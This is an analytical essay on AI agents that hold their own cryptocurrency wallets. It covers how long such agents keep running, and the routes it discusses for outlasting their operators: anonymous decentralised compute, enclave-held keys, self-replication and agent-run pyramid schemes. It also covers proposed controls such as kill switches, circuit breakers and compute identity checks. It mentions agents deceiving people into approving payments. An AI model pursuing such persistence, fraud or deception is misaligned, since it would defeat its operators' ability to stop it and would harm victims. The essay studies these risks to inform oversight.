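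The assassination contract has a practical weakness because it cannot observe events outside the blockchain and needs an outside service to report them. Allen and colleagues suggest that AI models used in such services should refuse requests that appear to support a crime. They accept that the models would sometimes refuse harmless requests and miss harmful ones, and that somebody could set up a service without safeguards.

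The pyramid scheme is more convincing, since people have already run one using smart contracts. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged 11 people over Forsage, which had taken in more than $300 million. The regulator couldn't delete the contracts, but it could charge the founders and promoters. An agent could do the promoting itself, which would leave fewer people to charge.

Marino and Juels concede that there are reasonable objections to their argument. One is that blockchains are less unstoppable than they sound, because exchanges run checks, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, the ledger is public, Ethereum intervened in 2016, and programmers can build "escape hatches" into contracts. Marino and Juels agree that these limits make the harms milder, and many of their own proposals rely on them. Another objection is that fears about AI errors, misuse and misbehaviour may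 be exaggerated, or that better training may solve much of the problem.

The objection that best fits Forsage is that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by an AI agent instead of a person. Marino and Juels reply that agents work at a larger scale, make mistakes, pursue intermediate goals such as gathering money, and may develop dangerous abilities. The point about scale is a good one, because a human fraudster can manage only so many schemes at once, while an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent. But that is a difference in quantity, so their description of these harms as "categorically new" seems too strong.

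### What a wallet adds

Allen and colleagues reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Juels is both an editor and an author of their survey, so the two works are less opposed than they may appear.

The survey distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous." AI researchers use it for a system that acts on what it perceives and learns rather than only following fixed rules. Blockchain developers use it for a program that resists tampering and shutdown. Modern agents have a good deal of the first kind of autonomy, with or without money, but not necessarily the second, because an administrator can shut down the server. A wallet adds neither kind, but it lets the agent pay without waiting for a person's approval, which Allen and colleagues call automation. They also point out that software can make payments through banks, though a blockchain has the advantage of treating an agent's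 payment exactly like a person's.

In the case of the pyramid scheme, the survey is right that the operator can switch off the agent, and Marino and Juels are right that the contract will remain afterward. The contract doesn't remain because the agent has a wallet, since a contract written by a person or by an agent without money would also outlast its author.

The survey's reply holds only if the operator is willing to act. If the operator profits from the scheme, outsiders have to find the machine and persuade somebody else to stop it. If the operator has died or lost interest, nobody may be paying attention. Allen and colleagues take these cases seriously, asking how anyone could reliably shut down an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls, and who counts as its operator if no human directs its transactions.

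### How long the money lasts

A simple model shows what an agent's own money changes. Let B be the agent's balance, c its daily running cost and y its daily income. If the principal pays the bills, cutting the budget stops the agent at once, or as soon as any prepaid computing time runs out. If the agent pays and c is greater than y, it lasts

B / (c − y) days.

If y is at least as large as c, the agent has no financial limit.

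Suppose an agent has $50,000, costs $120 a day to run and earns $20 a day. It loses $100 a day, so it lasts 500 days. These figures, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

| Daily cost | Daily income | How long $50,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $0 | 417 days |
| $120 | $20 | 500 days |
| $120 | $100 | 2,500 days, or nearly 7 years |
| $120 | $120 or more | No financial limit |
| $24 | $0 | 2,083 days, or nearly 6 years |
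| $24 | $20 | 12,500 days, or about 34 years |

Cheap computing matters at least as much as income to how long an agent can keep running. An agent that costs $24 a day and earns nothing lasts far longer than one that costs $120 a day and earns $20, if both start with the same amount of money. The $24 figure comes from a claim by MiniMax, an AI developer, that one of its models can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue covers the total cost of computing, paid tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

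Qu and colleagues describe an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, slightly more than MiniMax's $24. But the $200 figure comes from one developer's report of a single week and leaves out the agent's costs, and nobody knows whether a site would keep paying for that many posts. Manus, a leading agent at the time, completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance work. Newer agents may well do better, but Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April 2026 that agents could support themselves for long. The trading and shopkeeping experiments in the previous section mostly lost money.

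An agent that earns more than it spends on average can still go bankrupt after a run of bad days. If its daily results are independent, with an average surplus of m and a standard deviation of s, the chance that it ever runs out of money is roughly e^(−2mB/s²), where B is its starting balance. Suppose the agent with $50,000 averages a surplus of $10 a day. If it sells data at a fixed price and its daily results have a standard deviation of about $200, the chance is practically zero. If it trades cryptocurrency and the standard deviation is $1,000, the chance is about 37%.

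The balance in the formula includes only money the agent can spend, so frozen stablecoins and memecoins nobody will buy don't count. If an issuer froze half of the $50,000 in the first example, the agent would have 250 days left.

Copying itself would not help an agent that loses money. Ten copies that each cost $120 a day and earn $20 would lose $1,000 a day and use up $50,000 in 50 days. For a profitable agent, copies are insurance against being shut down. Qu and colleagues write that a family of copies persists when it starts new ones faster than people can shut them down. In replication tests, models have completed many of the necessary steps, but not the whole sequence on outside computers.

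The formula gives the time until the agent can't pay its bills, but somebody could stop it sooner. Qu and colleagues say that shutting down a self-funded agent on a single machine disables it "irrespective of its balance". If the operator shuts it down on day 3, the agent stops with $49,700 unspent.

Having its own money does change what happens to an agent that everyone forgets about. An agent whose principal pays its bills stops when the payments stop, while one with its own $50,000 keeps running for more than a year. Forgotten agents that keep running may turn out to be a more common problem than agents that resist their operators, because neglect is enough to cause it.

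### What the money has to buy

An agent with a full wallet still needs four things:

- a supplier of computing that accepts its payments
- access to a model, either as a service or as a copy of the weights
- a private key that the operator can't take
- somebody to sign contracts and handle physical goods

A person can easily buy computing with their name and a bank card, but an AI agent might struggle to open its own account, since the models in AISI's tests had difficulty with identity checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that computing providers already collect a lot of information about customers' identities, much of it for billing. An agent typically runs on an account that its operator opened, so the provider can contact the operator or close the account.

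*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, claims that anyone can now buy computing on decentralised networks without an account or any company's consent. These networks rent out machines belonging to many separate owners. Qu and colleagues also report that a growing number of cloud services accept cryptocurrency, though a supplier that accepts it can still ask for the buyer's name.

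An unidentified customer can buy some computing, but the supply is fairly small and may not stay cheap. Wu found that one network listed 327,000 devices, including old and fake registrations, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day. On another network, providers received 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as customers paid them. If those subsidies ended, prices could rise sharply, and an agent with enough money to run for 500 days might last only a few weeks. Allen and colleagues expect decentralised networks to be cheaper for small jobs, such as running a model, but say there isn't enough data to predict costs reliably.

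Access to a model depends on whether the agent uses a vendor's service or open weights, which are model files that anyone can download.

An agent that runs on a vendor's model relies on the vendor's servers for each decision. The vendor can change the model, and if it withdraws the model or closes the account, the agent still has money but no way to decide how to spend it. Qu and colleagues say that some services sell access to models for cryptocurrency, and Allen and colleagues note that some free services have anonymous users. An unidentified customer can therefore get access, but the vendor can still cut it off. The vendor also receives the text of each request, so it might notice if a customer is using the model to write a pyramid scheme.

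If an agent runs on open weights, nobody has to identify themselves and the developer can't recall the file, but the agent needs a much more powerful machine than it would to use a vendor's model remotely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 35 gigabytes if the operator compresses each weight to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The agent therefore no longer depends on a model vendor, but it depends more on whoever supplies its computers. That supplier probably knows less than the vendor would about what the agent is doing, because computing providers typically can't inspect their customers' data, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. If the agent starts a fraud, someone outside has to tell the provider.

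A private key is free and requires no identification, but an operator who set up the wallet may well have a copy unless the key was generated inside an enclave. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls an agent with enclave-held keys "sovereign" and says that responsibility for it is spread across model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can inspect or stop it. The paper cites Spore.fun, an experiment begun in 2024, in which agents with their own wallets issued tokens to cover their running costs and created successor agents.

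The machine's host can still turn such an agent off, so the claim that nobody can stop it is too strong. Allen and colleagues explain that the host may also be able to interrupt an enclave and restore an earlier saved state, which erases everything the agent has recorded since. The host could then give the agent different information from what it received the first time. Groups of enclaves can guard against this by keeping a shared count of their latest states, or by recording it on a blockchain, but developers often implement these defenses incorrectly.

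Running out of money can also end an agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that some Spore.fun agents died out under real market pressure. Qu and colleagues write that most agents with their own wallets depend on issuing memecoins, which is a fragile source of income.

An agent can't buy legal standing. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, writes that the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software makes the payments. An agent can pay people to do physical jobs, as Lobstar Wilde did, and Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can hire people. That works for an errand, where neither side needs to know much about the other. But a warehouse lease or a business licence requires a person or company that others can sue. Whoever signs for the agent can also cheat it, and the agent can't take them to court.

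Legal reforms could change an agent's relationship to the people who run it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an "algorithmic corporation" that would tie together all of a user's agents, make contracts and spend money on the user's behalf. The agents would still have a user, so they wouldn't be independent. Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal status under which others could sue or fine an agent and require it to carry insurance. They worry that people would use this status to escape blame for the agents they launch. They prefer making the agent's assets available for seizure while also holding liable the people who enabled the agent or profited from it.

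### What is left of the principal's control

An AI agent with its own money can cause losses beyond the budget its operator gives it, though other limits on those losses remain. Suppose the market research firm stops topping up its agent's $1,000 monthly budget. An agent with no other money can spend only what is left of that budget, but one with $50,000 of its own can keep buying useless data or start a pyramid scheme, and the firm may be legally responsible for the result.

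The firm can still watch the wallet on the public ledger, shut down the server and close the account with the model's vendor. But it has to notice the problem and act. A budget that runs out stops the agent's spending even if the firm isn't paying attention, unless the budget renews automatically. So a firm that gives an agent its own money needs to supervise it more closely.

Gong adds that delegation now has several layers, since the firm relies on an agent, which relies on a model, a data provider, a wallet company and perhaps other agents. Each can fail or exceed its instructions, and checking the agent alone won't reveal every such problem. He proposes "bounded autonomy", which means increasing the range of things an agent can safely do without trying to make it as independent as possible. This seems sensible for most firms, since they want the data and don't need an agent that can keep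 running after they close.

Some developers have reasons to make an agent independent. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't rely on any one platform is harder to disrupt, which can make it more profitable. But a developer who wants the profits also wants access to them. Qu and colleagues expect developers to start with wallets they share with their agents, or with agents that pass part of their surplus to the developer. A shared wallet lets the developer stop the agent by withdrawing the money. An agent with a separate wallet is more likely to come from somebody running an open-ended experiment than from a business.

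An agent's money could also be used to compensate its victims. Human agents sometimes post a bond, which they lose if they break their promises. An AI agent's funds could similarly be locked in a smart contract that pays compensation when a court or arbitrator orders it. The threat of losing the bond might do little to deter a program that has no interest in money, but victims could collect something even when the developer is anonymous and they would otherwise get nothing.

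### Testing, limits and monitoring

Marino and Juels propose testing agents before release, even if the developer doesn't plan to give them a wallet, because an agent may learn to use one by itself. The tests would measure whether an agent tends to create fraudulent contracts or hide its transactions, and whether access to money makes it better at things like copying itself. They also say the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability. That category is too broad to be very useful, because it would include both an agent that buys records for half a cent each and one that can steal from smart contracts. Tests of specific harmful behaviour are more informative, but people who intend to commit fraud won't run them, and anybody can retrain an open-weight model after it has passed.

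Marino and Juels suggest caps on funding and spending, wallets that need a signature from a person or a more trusted agent, reversible transactions, and kill switches in contracts that agents create. A kill switch would let someone stop the pyramid scheme that keeps running after its author is gone. But the agent writes the contract, so it could leave the switch out unless the software that publishes its contracts rejects any without one. Whoever controls the switch could also abuse it against an honest business. Reversible transactions would help the firm recover a mistaken payment, but a data seller who has already delivered the data could lose the money. Marino and Juels recognise that cryptocurrency users will resist broad controls, and recommend applying the controls only to agents.

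Applying controls only to agents requires knowing which accounts belong to them. Marino and Juels want exchanges and wallet companies to watch known agent accounts, and researchers to look for patterns that reveal unknown ones. Attempts to count the agents among x402's customers show how hard it is to identify them. Monitoring for fraud may work better than monitoring for AI, since a pyramid scheme harms its victims the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

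Allen and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. They prefer these to relying on an agent's reputation, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. Circuit breakers would suit sudden failures such as Lobstar Wilde's gift, but they would not catch an agent that wastes $50 every day.

Marino and Juels also propose that stablecoin issuers ask for evidence of human approval, such as a face or fingerprint scan in an app, before allowing an unusual payment. This uses a power that issuers already have over their tokens. However, they don't know who owns most self-hosted wallets, so they wouldn't know whose scan to expect. Marino and Juels add that an agent might deceive people into approving payments without proper scrutiny.

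### Identity checks for renting computers

Every agent needs a computer to run on, so governments could require computing providers to identify their customers as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed this for customers who rent very large amounts of computing. Providers would find out who the customer is, what the computing is for and whether the customer is renting it to someone else. They would also keep records and share information with each other to catch evasion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers refuse unverified customers above set thresholds and let regulators inspect their records.

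Both proposals are mainly about developing powerful AI models, which takes far more computing power than running a single agent. The same is true of a rule that the US Commerce Department published on 19 November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies connected with China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask whether the data centre has such customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An agent running a 70-billion-weight model on two H100s would use less than 0.3% of that amount, and the rule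 applies based on a company's country, not on whether the company's customer is a person or a program.

The rule shows how difficult the checks can be. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information. An agent that rents from a reseller would pose the same problem. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions the rule's legal basis, because the department had advised that providing computing as a service fell outside its export rules.

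An earlier US proposal, from 2024, would have come closer to covering small agents. Cloud providers would have had to work out which customers were foreign and record their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, along with the wallet address of any who paid in cryptocurrency. CDT, a US civil liberties group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that American customers would have to prove their status too, that providers would keep too much data for too long, and that some required disclosures would break privacy law.

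A high threshold protects ordinary customers' privacy but misses nearly every self-funded agent. A threshold low enough to catch those agents would also cover students and small businesses that rent a single machine. Criminals could still use someone else's identity, as they do with bank accounts.

The wallet addresses would be useful to investigators, though. When an agent uses a public blockchain to pay for its own computing, anyone can see the transfer. If investigators recognise the provider's address, they can ask the provider which account the payment was for. They could then trace the pyramid scheme's proceeds to the machine that runs the agent, even if the customer had given a false name. When an operator pays by card, the payment doesn't link the agent's wallet to its server, so an agent that pays for its own computing could be easier to find.

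Customer checks can't identify an operator who runs an open-weight model on a home computer, because there is no provider to ask for a name. But that operator can unplug the computer, however much money the agent has.
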